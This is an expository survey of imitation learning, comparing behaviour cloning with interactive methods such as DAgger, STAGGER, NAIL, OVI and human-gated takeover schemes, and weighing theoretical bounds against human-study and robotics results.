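This counting argument works for any training loss if the learner fits the demonstrations perfectly. Log loss matters when the fit is imperfect. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the factor $T$ can return to the bound for a learner trained to minimise its number of wrong actions, but it doesn't return to the log-loss bound.

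A second theorem shows that interaction can't improve on this in general. There is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $T/n$ after $n$ runs. This holds even though a single mistake lowers the score by only 1 point. For instance, a rare state might appear at the start of about one run in $n$ and last for the whole run. A learner that has never seen the expert act there may be wrong $T$ times, and watching its own runs doesn't make the rare state appear any sooner.

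Interaction still has an advantage for learners with a separate policy for each step. For them, the bound for a log-loss version of DAgger replaces $R$ with $\mu$, the most reward a single mistake can lose, which the DAgger guarantee calls $u$. If the expert acts partly at random, cloning's shortfall can shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but in general interaction can't avoid this slower rate either.

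Foster and colleagues tested the claim that longer tasks are no harder to clone. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The experts were trained neural networks, and each learner had its expert's architecture with fresh random weights, so it could represent the expert's behavior. Runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the expert always averaged 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall from the expert's reward hardly depended on length in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in Beamrider. It rose with length in a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the expert, which has to be a more complex network when the sequences are longer.

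These tests included no interactive method. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) directly compared cloning with an interactive method on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. The expert was a language model improved with reinforcement learning, and the student was a fresh copy of the original model. Cloning the expert's answers brought the student up to the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the expert rates how probable each part of it is, gave no higher accuracy and no faster learning.

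### What changes when the expert is paid by the label

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so a run in which the expert labels every state counts the same as a demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead. Each state in an ordinary demonstration costs 1, and each state the expert labels in the learner's run costs $C$, with $C\ge 1$.

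Their algorithm, STAGGER, asks for one answer per run. The current policy performs the task, the program picks one state at random from the run, the expert labels it, and the policy updates before the next run. The assumptions are again a deterministic expert and a learner that can represent it. After $N$ answers, and leaving out a term for the failure probability, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\mu T\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

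The same money buys $CN/T$ demonstrations, for which cloning's bound is of order

$$\frac{RT\log|\Pi|}{CN}.$$

STAGGER has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. Every label comes from a different run, so $N$ labels count as $N$ tests of the policy instead of $N/T$. The labels also come from the learner's own states, so each remaining disagreement loses at most $\mu$, whereas a disagreement on the expert's path can lose all of $R$.

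If $R=100$ and $\mu=5$, the break-even price is 20. With $T=100$, $\log|\Pi|=10$ and a budget of 100,000 demonstrated steps (1,000 demonstrations), the bounds without constants are as follows.

| Price of an answer, $C$ | Answers the budget buys | STAGGER's bound | Cloning's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 2 | 1 |

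These are upper limits, so a lower limit doesn't prove the learner will do better. If one irreversible action can lose everything, $\mu$ is 100 and the break-even price drops to 1.

The comparison leaves out the effort of running the learner. Collecting 50,000 single answers means running the learner 50,000 times, which is easy in a simulator but not on a robot that someone has to supervise. A person who answers about one isolated state also has to work out what has happened so far in the run. Li and Zhang note that a short takeover may require less effort than separate questions about each of its states, but they leave estimating the effort of takeovers to later work.

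Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps per run. At $C=1$ it did better than cloning and varied less between repetitions, especially on the harder tasks. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The experts were programs, so Li and Zhang chose the value of $C$ instead of measuring it. The label budgets were also small, at 400 for Hopper and Ant. The cloned learner received its states in order along a demonstration, so it saw less than half of one run, while STAGGER's 400 states came from 400 runs. Some of STAGGER's lead may therefore come from seeing more varied states, regardless of whether the learner or the expert reached them. Li and Zhang justify the design by saying that these tasks are not very sensitive to run length, and they acknowledge that their theory covers discrete actions while these tasks have continuous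 ones.

Most projects already have some demonstrations. WARM-STAGGER discards every policy that contradicts them and then proceeds like STAGGER. Its guarantee is about as strong as the better of two guarantees, one from the demonstrations alone and one from help at the learner's states alone, although the part for the demonstrations can be weaker by up to a factor of $T$.

Li and Zhang also construct a task where the combination works much better than either source alone. The expert walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. A cloned learner gets stuck there because no demonstration shows how to leave. STAGGER starts with no knowledge, so it keeps falling off the cliff and learns little about the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and needs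 only a few expert answers to learn how to leave the rest area. In a simulation with runs of 100 steps, 800 demonstrated steps were enough to give WARM-STAGGER a clear lead at equal cost, but with 200 it still had to explore the edge first.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert's demonstrations visit the states the learner will reach. They measure the second property by $D$, the largest value, over all states, of the learner's probability of being in a state divided by the expert's.

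In the easy regime the learner can represent the expert, and enough demonstrations drive its error to zero. In the hard regime it can't represent the expert, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits, so $D$ is infinite and the learner needs the expert's help at its own states. Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the learner is limited but $D$ is finite. If the learner's error rate on the expert's states is $\epsilon$, cloning then costs at most

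$$\min(TD\mu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon)$$

more than the expert. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\mu=1$, this is 4 for $D=4$ and 100 for $D=1{,}000$.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that use a simulator to find out where the learner goes and then adjust the training loss on the existing demonstrations. Under assumptions that vary by method, ALICE removes the dependence on $D$ without querying the expert again. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on common imitation benchmarks, which they place in the easy regime, so success on such a benchmark is weak evidence that cloning will work on a harder task.

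The regimes assume unlimited data and a reliable expert. With finite data, a learner that can represent its expert may still fail badly. Two theorems from 2025 and 2026 show how this can happen.

### Steering angles instead of buttons

Foster's argument relies on runs in which the learner never disagrees with the expert. This makes sense for a choice between four buttons, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner trained on finitely many examples will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. It disagrees slightly at the first step of every run, so $p$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

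Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that these slight disagreements can grow exponentially. Their main theorem concerns tasks that look harmless. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly to the state, and the effect of any disturbance dies out quickly, both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. It may use the demonstrations in any way, but it must end up with a simple policy, one that has no memory, responds smoothly to the state and adds at most the same random noise everywhere. Let $\epsilon_n$ be an error on the expert's states that some learner can reach with $n$ demonstrations. Every method that returns simple policies then has, on at least one task in the family, an error in its own runs of at least order

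$$\min(1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;c),$$

where the cap $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

A simplified version of their construction shows where the growth comes from. Let the state be one number that changes by $x_{t+1}=\pm 1.1\,x_t+a_t$, where $a_t$ is the action. The expert knows the sign and cancels any deviation from 0. In the demonstrations $x$ is always 0, so the sign can't be learned from them. A learner that drifts to $x=0.001$ and responds with $a=kx$ multiplies its deviation at each step by $1.1+k$ if the sign is plus and by $-1.1+k$ if it is minus. Whatever $k$ is, one of these factors has a size of at least 1.1, so after 100 steps the deviation can be nearly 14. The full proof uses two-dimensional systems that would settle down without any control input.

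The result is stronger if the uncontrolled system is itself unstable. The factor becomes $2^T$, up to a constant cap, and it applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, including those whose policies have memory. The theorem requires the number of state dimensions to be at least roughly a multiple of $\log T$.

The theorems don't cover methods that query the expert. In the example, one expert action at $x=0.001$ would reveal the sign, so interaction can help. Other remedies take less effort than interaction. Another theorem shows that plain cloning's error grows only polynomially with $T$ if the expert stabilises the system and its own states are sufficiently spread out. Noise in the expert's actions can produce that spread. In experiments on their hard construction, Simchowitz and colleagues also found that a policy that commits to several actions at a time avoided the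 exponential growth.

### Experts who make slips

A clerk who knows the rules may still sometimes enter the wrong account. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with an ideal expert. At each step, with probability $\eta$, an action drawn from a noise distribution replaces the expert's action. The learner sees only the noisy actions but aims to perform as well as the ideal expert, whose policy it can represent.

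If the ideal expert is deterministic and the learner knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution, cloning needs a number of demonstrations of order

$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon}$$

to bring the distribution of its runs within $\epsilon$ of the ideal expert's. In the worst case no offline method escapes exponential growth in $T$. For $\eta=0.05$ and $T=100$ the first factor is about 187. At that rate only one demonstration in 169 is free of slips from beginning to end, so the recordings say little about the later steps of a correct run. In Spencer's terms, $D$ is finite but can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

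Interaction helps because a slip in an answer doesn't push the run off course. The learner carries out its own action and reaches the later steps, where each answer is still right 95% of the time. With known noise, an interactive algorithm called NAIL needs a number of runs of order $T^2\log|\Pi|/\big((1-\eta)^2\epsilon^2\big)$, even for an ideal expert that acts partly at random. A second algorithm doesn't need to know the noise. It assumes that the ideal expert is deterministic, that $\eta\le\alpha$, and that the noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$, with $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$. The number of runs it needs is then of order

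$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\,\epsilon},$$

which doesn't depend on $T$ at all.

Sriraman and colleagues trained a small language model to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out each intermediate sum. The model learned fastest by cloning when the expert made no errors. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of an error at each token and corrupted everything after its first error. The model reached perfect accuracy with two versions of NAIL. It learned nothing in over a million interactions with either cloning or standard on-policy distillation, even though distillation also queries the expert at the learner's states. The main difference is that NAIL has the learner always take its most probable action during its runs, while standard distillation samples actions at random. Random choices can take the learner off the correct path, much as the expert's errors do.

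### Learners that can't copy the expert

Misspecification can make interaction valuable even when there is only one decision, so that no errors can compound. Zhang and colleagues treat a language model's whole answer as a single action. Suppose the expert always answers correctly and the learner can represent some policy that does too. Let $K$ be the largest ratio, over all questions and answers, of that policy's probability of giving the answer to the expert's. On some such problem, any method that trains only on $N$ recorded answers has an expected shortfall of at least order

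$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{K\log|\Pi|}{N}\right).$$

If the expert usually solves a problem with a short argument that the learner can't follow, and uses a longer method that the learner could manage in only one of every 1,000 answers, the expert's answers rarely show the learner something it can use, and $K$ is about 1,000. When the learner writes its own answers and the expert rates them, the longer method can come up much more often.

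Following the expert's ratings doesn't always lead a limited learner to success. Zhang and colleagues split the rating of an answer into a part proportional to its reward, with weight $\alpha$, a part that depends only on the question, and a remainder for the expert's other preferences. They assume that for any policy whose average rating is within $\epsilon$ of the best, the average remainder is at most $\delta$ higher than for the best representable policy. The average reward of any such policy is then at most $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$ below that of the best representable policy. The assumption holds if the expert cares about little besides success, or if its other preferences concern things the learner can't vary.

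In their illustration, an action is a point in the plane and succeeds if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The expert's actions scatter around $(-2, 2)$. One learner can move the centre of its policy only along the vertical axis. Its closest match to the expert's policy is centred on $(0,2)$ and succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another learner can move its centre only along the diagonal $y = x$. Its closest match is centred on $(0,0)$ and succeeds half the time, although a policy centred on $(2,2)$ would also succeed 97.7% of the time. This learner does worse because it tries to match the expert's horizontal position, which has no effect on success.

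The choice of teacher made a similar difference in practice. Zhang and colleagues separately distilled two 7-billion-parameter models into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student and tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and to 27.1% with the other. The better teacher had the smaller estimated value of $(\epsilon+\delta)/\alpha$.

Questions at the learner's states may also need to be paired with a different training method. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) paired experts that had 64 neurons per layer with learners that had 2 to 64. With 64 neurons per layer, learners trained by cloning or DAgger did well on all four control tasks. Both methods got worse as the learner shrank, so labels from the learner's own states didn't make up for its limited capacity. The paper's algorithm, OVI, kept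 performing well even at the smallest width.

OVI uses the same expert actions as DAgger but doesn't try to copy them all. It assumes only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward for each action if the expert acts from then on. This can be much simpler than the expert's policy. A clerk may enter receipts in whatever order they lie on the desk. To predict the next entry, a learner would need to see the desk, but every order leads to the same finished claim. At each step of the task, OVI repeatedly looks for a candidate value function under which the expert's actions look most superior to the learner's, then moves the learner towards actions that function rates highly. The number of questions it needs depends on the set $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate value functions and not on the set of policies. For $A$ possible actions and a shortfall of $\epsilon$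 it is of order

$$\frac{T^5R^4\log A\,\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\epsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors. That is far too large to serve as a budget, but the theorem shows what interaction makes possible. With recordings alone and the same assumption, the number of demonstrations can grow in proportion to the number of states, even for a task of two steps with only two candidate value functions.

### What a practitioner would have to measure

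$C$ can be measured with a stopwatch. Suppose a clerk takes 5 seconds per entry on a fresh claim, and 40 seconds to read a half-finished claim and say what comes next. Then $C$ is 8, or more if the clerk also has to watch the run. To estimate $\mu$, the clerk can finish some claims from just after the agent's mistakes while someone counts the extra actions. A sample will miss rare disasters, so the project also needs a list of actions that nobody can undo.

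The learner's error on demonstrations held back from training indicates whether it can represent the expert. If the error keeps falling towards zero as demonstrations are added, the task is probably in the easy regime. If it levels off but drops with a larger network or an extra input, the learner is misspecified. The expert can then label a few hundred states chosen at random from the learner's runs, to measure its error on the states it actually visits. If that error is much higher than on the demonstrations, the next step is to check whether the demonstrations include similar states. If they do, reweighting the demonstrations with a simulator may be enough, but otherwise the expert has to supply new labels.

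When actions are continuous, a learner's error on recorded demonstrations can keep falling during training while its runs get worse, as happened in experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues. A direct test is to disturb the learner slightly mid-run and see whether the deviation shrinks or grows.

The expert's slip rate can be measured too, by having a second expert check a sample of the recorded actions. The important quantity is the slip rate multiplied by the number of steps. At 5% per step, the factor in the cloning bound is about 3 for a claim of 20 entries, but 187 for a task of 100 steps.

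If the learner is clearly too limited to copy the expert, the project should also test the expert's feedback before paying for much of it. The agent can attempt the same claims several times, and the clerk can rate the attempts without knowing which ones the accounts department accepted. If the clerk doesn't rate the accepted attempts higher than the rejected ones, more of the same feedback is unlikely to help this learner, even if it is cheap.

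## Can correcting the learner's states teach worse than ordinary demonstrations?

Most guarantees for on-policy correction assume that the expert labels states the learner reached by mistake as well as states the expert would choose. Laskey and colleagues doubted this for human teachers. Someone who labels a finished run never sees what the suggested action would have done. The right action in such a state may also be more complicated than anything in a normal performance, which gives the learner more to learn. They tested these concerns with simulations, a study of ten people and a proof. In the human study, the robot performed better when trained on ordinary demonstrations.

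### An advantage that vanished in a grid world

Laskey and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in simulation, using a program as the teacher to exclude human error. They generated 100 grids of 15 by 15 cells, and a robot moved through each in runs of 30 steps. The robot gained 10 points at the goal and lost 10 if it touched a penalty cell, which 8% of the cells were. On 16% of its moves, it landed in a different neighbouring cell from the one it chose.

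When the learner was a linear classifier, too simple to represent the teacher's policy, DAgger did better, though neither method reached the teacher's score. With 100-level decision trees, both methods reached that score with about the same amount of data. Random errors in the labels slowed both methods equally. These results fit the later theory, in which a learner that can represent its teacher's policy generally gains little from interaction.

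The grid is an easy setting for cloning, however. A run of 30 steps contains almost five accidental moves on average, so the teacher's own demonstrations show how to get back on course. The grid also has only 225 cells, few enough for a deep tree to learn an answer for nearly every one. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a different result on a harder task. Cloning from 26,373 labels on the teacher's runs gave 66.7% success, while DAgger with the same number of labels gave 87.8%. With 111,555 labels, cloning still reached only 78.8%, against 90.7% for DAgger. More data from the teacher's states can therefore be a poor substitute for data from the learner's.

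### Ten people and a cluster of objects

In the human study, each of the ten students used both methods to teach a deep neural network that controlled the object-pushing robot. Robots trained on 60 ordinary demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of test arrangements, compared with 40% for robots trained with retroactive labels on the last 40 runs.

To find out why, Laskey and colleagues tested how well each network predicted its own teacher's answers on runs held back from training. With retroactive labels, the average error was 3.4 mm in the arm's extension and 0.014 radians in its rotation, against 2.1 mm and 0.009 radians with ordinary demonstrations. These errors are large, since a single action can extend the arm by at most 10 mm and turn it by at most 0.026 radians. They suggest that the corrective manoeuvres, such as backing up or quickly changing direction, were harder to learn. But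 the held-back runs came from each method's own data, so careless labels would also have raised the error. The differences are also only 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

In a further check, five of the participants drove the robot through five demonstrations each, then tried to give the same commands again through the labelling interface. Their labels correlated with their own driving at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, so they accounted for only 36% of the variation in rotation and 5% in translation. No learner had led the robot anywhere unusual in these runs, so the mismatch must come from how people gave their labels.

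The check is small and covers one interface, with a mouse and a half-speed video. A person whose answers were right but slightly late would also get a low correlation. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) offers another explanation, which is that people's offline labels may not distinguish a minor course correction from a sharp turn, or capture the combination of actions a manoeuvre needs.

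### How a bad first policy can confirm itself

On-policy correction can teach worse than ordinary demonstrations even when every correction is perfect. Laskey and colleagues simulated a robot that has to reach the centre of a plane. The robot becomes four times as heavy in one far corner, so it needs different forces there, but the learner can represent only a single linear rule for the whole plane. The expert never enters that corner, so cloning its demonstrations produces a rule that suits the rest of the plane and matches the expert's performance. DAgger's learner strays into the corner, receives correct answers there, and then tries to fit one rule to both regions. Over 200 trials, it failed to reach the expert's performance.

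The proof uses a smaller example. A learner makes three moves down a branching tree and can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert chooses left at the first junction, then left everywhere on the left side of the tree and right everywhere on the right side. For both expert and learner, choosing left at the first junction has a 1 in 4 chance of leading to the right side. All other moves work as intended.

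| Run | Expert's answers | Lefts | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstration without a slip (3 in 4) | left, left, left | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary demonstration with a slip (1 in 4) | left, right, right | 1 | 2 |
| Run of a learner that always goes right | left, right, right | 1 | 2 |

The learner picks whichever policy agrees with more of the recorded answers. An ordinary demonstration contains 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights on average, so with enough demonstrations, cloning produces "always left". This is the better policy because it disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run on average, while "always right" disagrees once in every run.

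DAgger also starts from a few ordinary demonstrations. If more than three quarters of them contain a slip, the rights outnumber the lefts and the first policy is "always right". Each run of this policy then adds one left and two rights to the data, which increases the majority for right by one. The learner is therefore further from the correct policy after a thousand more runs than after ten. The chance of such a start is 1 in 4 with one initial demonstration, 1 in 16 with two and about 1 in 2,400 with ten, and it never reaches zero.

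This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the data it collected. In every run, the expert disagrees with the choice at the first junction but agrees with two choices further down, so "always right" matches two thirds of the expert's answers and "always left" matches only one third.

The trap depends on misspecification, meaning that the learner cannot represent the expert's behavior in all the states it is trained on. If the learner could give one answer at the first junction and another on the right side, it would fit all the expert's answers and go left from the next round on. Similarly, a learner with a separate rule for the heavy corner could copy the expert in both regions. In the robot example, the misspecification is easy to miss because the linear rule fits the expert's own runs well and its limits appear only in states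 the expert avoids.

Laskey and colleagues mention that a developer can use a more flexible model, which may need more data, or take account of the reward that follows each action, as AggreVaTe does. A less demanding remedy may be to mix in ordinary demonstrations. In the example, an ordinary demonstration adds two more lefts than rights on average, while a run of the bad policy adds one more right than left. Adding one fresh demonstration for every corrected run would therefore eventually restore the majority for left, even with the same limited learner.

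### Were the states to blame, or the labels?

The human study changed both the states and the way people gave their answers, so the gap between 60% and 40% doesn't show which change made the results worse. The five-person check points to the labelling, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap the labelling explains.

In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, live corrections taught better than ordinary demonstrations. Forty-two people taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. For cloning, they drove the car themselves. For DAgger, they turned the steering wheel to show what the car should be doing while the learner drove. The car stopped an average of 24.8 units from the ball with DAgger and 28.2 with cloning (p = .01). In both conditions, people watched the learner's latest attempt before giving more help. This makes the comparison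 fairer, because *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (Zang, Tian and colleagues) found that people give better demonstrations when they can interact with a learner, partly because they adapt to its performance.

In the same study, people tended to turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late. Schrum and colleagues computed the ideal steering for 16 prepared runs, had each person label those runs, and used the results to train a program that corrects for that person's habits. On those runs, it improved the labels by 37.6%. When DAgger trained on corrected labels, the average distance to the ball fell to 20.4, from 24.8 with uncorrected ones. The correction helped most for people whose labels tended to come late. In this task, then, uncorrected human labels at the learner's states taught better than ordinary demonstrations, but not as well as corrected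 labels.

Evidence on effort is mixed. Schrum's participants reported about the same workload for DAgger and cloning (p = .87). They rated DAgger with corrected labels as clearly less work than plain DAgger, although they did the same job in both, so these ratings partly reflect how well the learner was doing. DAgger fared worse in Packard and Ontañón's (2018) *A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration*, in which 20 people taught a program to solve a logic puzzle. Under DAgger they proposed a move at every turn, but the program sometimes played the learner's move instead. They rated the mental effort at 4.65 out of 5, against 2.75 for a method that gave them full control whenever the learner was unsure. Fourteen stopped training DAgger because it didn't seem to be learning, while three gave that reason for the other method.

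Packard and Ontañón suspect that people found it jarring to make a move and end up on a different board from the one they expected. That would also explain why Schrum's participants minded labelling less, since they knew that the car would follow the learner throughout. The puzzle study had no condition with only ordinary demonstrations, so it can't show whether either kind of help it compared was better than those alone. People in the study also contradicted themselves without making mistakes, for instance by filling a row from left to right on one board and from right to left on another. A learner that copies single moves gets conflicting examples in such cases, whether the person or the learner is in control.

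Having a person take over is the usual remedy for poor labels. It also isolates the effect of the starting state better, because people control the robot in both conditions. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had operators steer a simulated robot arm by moving a smartphone. Retroactive labelling was impractical because a 30-second run at 20 actions per second has 600 states to label. After 30 initial demonstrations, the operators either gave more full demonstrations or watched the learner and took over when it had trouble. Both datasets contained the same number of human actions. One operator taught the arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to load a coffee machine.

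| Training data | Success at threading | Success at the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeover actions only | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers plus the learner's own actions, in equal shares | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Takeover actions alone did 1.4 points worse than full demonstrations on one task and 4.7 points better on the other. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions. With people in control throughout, there is no sign of Laskey's 20-point deficit, but no clear advantage either. Together with the five-person check, this makes retroactive labelling the likelier cause of much of that deficit, although the tasks and robots differ. The large gain in the last row came from a change in training. Mandlekar and colleagues applied both training methods to the same threading takeovers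 and got 75.3% success with one and 87.3% with the other. The comparison counts only the actions people took, not the time they spent watching the robot.

### Corrections by people in full control

People can act worse when they take over from a robot than when they give ordinary demonstrations. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with operating robots, as they supervised a simulated arm in three tasks. They scored each action by dividing the number of steps left to the goal after it by the number left after the best available action, so 1 is perfect and higher is worse. Takeover actions averaged 3.16 and ordinary demonstrations 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

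Part of this penalty may come from the measure. It relies on a trained program's estimate of the best action, so a person who grasps an object from the other side can score lower even with a sound plan. A detour of one step also changes the ratio more when the goal is close. Still, by the same estimates, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. A learner that copies every takeover would often replace its own action with one that is no better.

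Handing control from the robot to a person can itself add bad data. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) started with a robot that stood books upright in 40% of trials and fitted a belt onto pulleys in 20%. They collected 50 episodes with each of three methods: fresh demonstrations from starting positions where the robot tended to fail, takeovers in which a person took control, and gentle pushes on a handle while the robot kept moving. They used the data to train a small network that adjusts the original policy and uses force readings. Training on takeovers raised success to 55% on the books and 40% on the belt, while training on pushes raised it to 100% and 70%. The robot trained on takeovers sometimes made large, jerky movements, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the abrupt change of control.

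When they instead retrained the original network on the new episodes alone, success fell below its starting level by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt, averaged over all three kinds of data, including the fresh demonstrations. A small set of new examples can therefore damage a working policy even when the examples don't involve the learner's mistakes.

*FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of corrections teaching worse than ordinary demonstrations. The researchers let a large pretrained robot model fail at simulated household and desk tasks, and one operator recorded 2,400 successful recoveries from states around those failures. They then trained one copy of the model on only 2,320 of these recoveries and another on its old demonstrations, using the same number of updates for both.

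| Further training on | Success from new failure states | Success from the normal beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Both, in equal shares | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled the model's success rate after a failure but cut its success rate on the whole task by about two thirds. Some of this loss came from slowness rather than forgetting, because the model copied the slower movements produced by the operator's controller and many runs hit the 1,200-step limit. Mixing in old demonstrations recovered almost half of the loss, as the left-or-right example would suggest, but under a stricter time limit the model trained on the mixture succeeded in only 2.7% of normal runs, against 33.6% for the original model. The experiment didn't include a comparison with new demonstrations recorded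 over the same number of hours, so it shows that training on corrections alone was harmful but not what the best use of the operator's time would have been.

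## Who should decide when a person takes over?

The gating rule determines which of the learner's states an expert acts in, and therefore where the demonstrations start. Under the simplest rule, a person watches the learner and takes over at will. With human experts, this has largely replaced relabelling. Taking over gives people feedback on their actions and lets them prevent harm.

Partial control has drawbacks besides the apparent lag described earlier. Kelly and colleagues point out that people who know a machine is altering their commands often respond more forcefully, so person and machine work against each other. Two controllers that are each stable alone can also become unstable together if control switches between them at the wrong moments.

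### HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the driver

HG-DAgger (the first two letters stand for "human-gated") lets the person and the learner take turns but never mixes their commands.

1. The expert drives normally, and the learner trains on the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car is no longer safe, the expert takes control.
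4. The expert steers back to a safe, stable position. The recorder stores the expert's actions during this stretch, each paired with what the learner's sensors showed.
5. The expert hands control back, and the learner continues.
6. After several runs, the new pairs join the earlier data, the learner retrains, and the next round begins at line 2.

The action that the car carries out in state $x$ is therefore

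$$a = g(x)\,a_{\text{person}} + (1-g(x))\,a_{\text{learner}},$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the person considers the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. Nobody writes down which states are safe. The driver may also react to things the learner can't observe, such as a second parked car behind the nearest one.

In the experiments, the car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. In simulation, collisions and departures from the road fell faster and more steadily for the learner trained with HG-DAgger than for those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning. The DAgger learner became erratic in later rounds, when the person's steering took effect less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag in the controls made the person's labels worse.

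Kelly and colleagues then tested the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Across 5,000 recorded samples per method, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre, so these counts are only weak evidence, as they acknowledge.

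HG-DAgger also records the learner's "doubt" at each takeover, measured as the spread of outputs across an ensemble of networks trained for the same task. The average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers serves as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but the result suggests that a program could use doubt to decide when to call for help, so a person would no longer have to watch every run.

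### Disagreement and doubt as signals

The most direct sign that a learner needs help is that it is about to act differently from the expert. A program can check this by asking the expert, but that uses the expert's time, which the program is supposed to save. SafeDAgger, the method Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead trains a second network to predict the disagreement from the driving network's internal features. The second network estimates whether the driving network's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over, and only these states are added to the training data.

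Tests of SafeDAgger used a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. When the expert took over on the network's signal, even the initial cloned policy completed every test lap, with the expert driving 7.1% of the time on an empty track and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner completed every lap alone. It improved much faster than a learner that trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from DAgger's runs. A human driver couldn't take over as instantly as this program did, but the trend was similar in one further run where the network predicted disagreement a second ahead.

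Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that any fixed limit on how much the learner may disagree with the expert is too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. Their rule lets the learner act only if it disagrees little with the expert and has little doubt about what to do. They use doubt as a stand-in for danger because they assume that experts avoid dangerous places, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be near danger.

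They compared the two signals on balancing a pendulum upright, letting the learner act in the same share of possible states under each. The disagreement rule let the learner act across regions where it happened to agree with the expert, while the doubt rule kept it close to the training data. The combined rule saves a human expert little attention, because whenever doubt is low it still needs the expert's action to measure disagreement.

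### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

Some familiar states are still hard. Every demonstration of threading a ring over a peg passes through the moment when the ring meets the peg, so the learner has seen it often, but there is little room for error. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore trigger a takeover in state $s$ if

$$\nu(s) > c_{\text{new}} \quad\text{or}\quad 1-\hat q(s) > c_{\text{risk}}.$$

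Here $\nu(s)$ is the spread of an ensemble's outputs, which measures novelty. $\hat q(s)$ estimates the learner's chance of completing the task from $s$, discounted for delay, so $1-\hat q(s)$ measures risk. A separate network learns $\hat q$ from earlier runs, which must be labeled by whether they reached the goal.

The supervisor chooses a budget $b$, the share of steps at which a request for help is acceptable, and this determines the two limits. With $b=0.01$, each limit is the value that only 1% of the learner's past states exceed. Either signal can trigger a request, so the total share of requests can be higher than the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered takeovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

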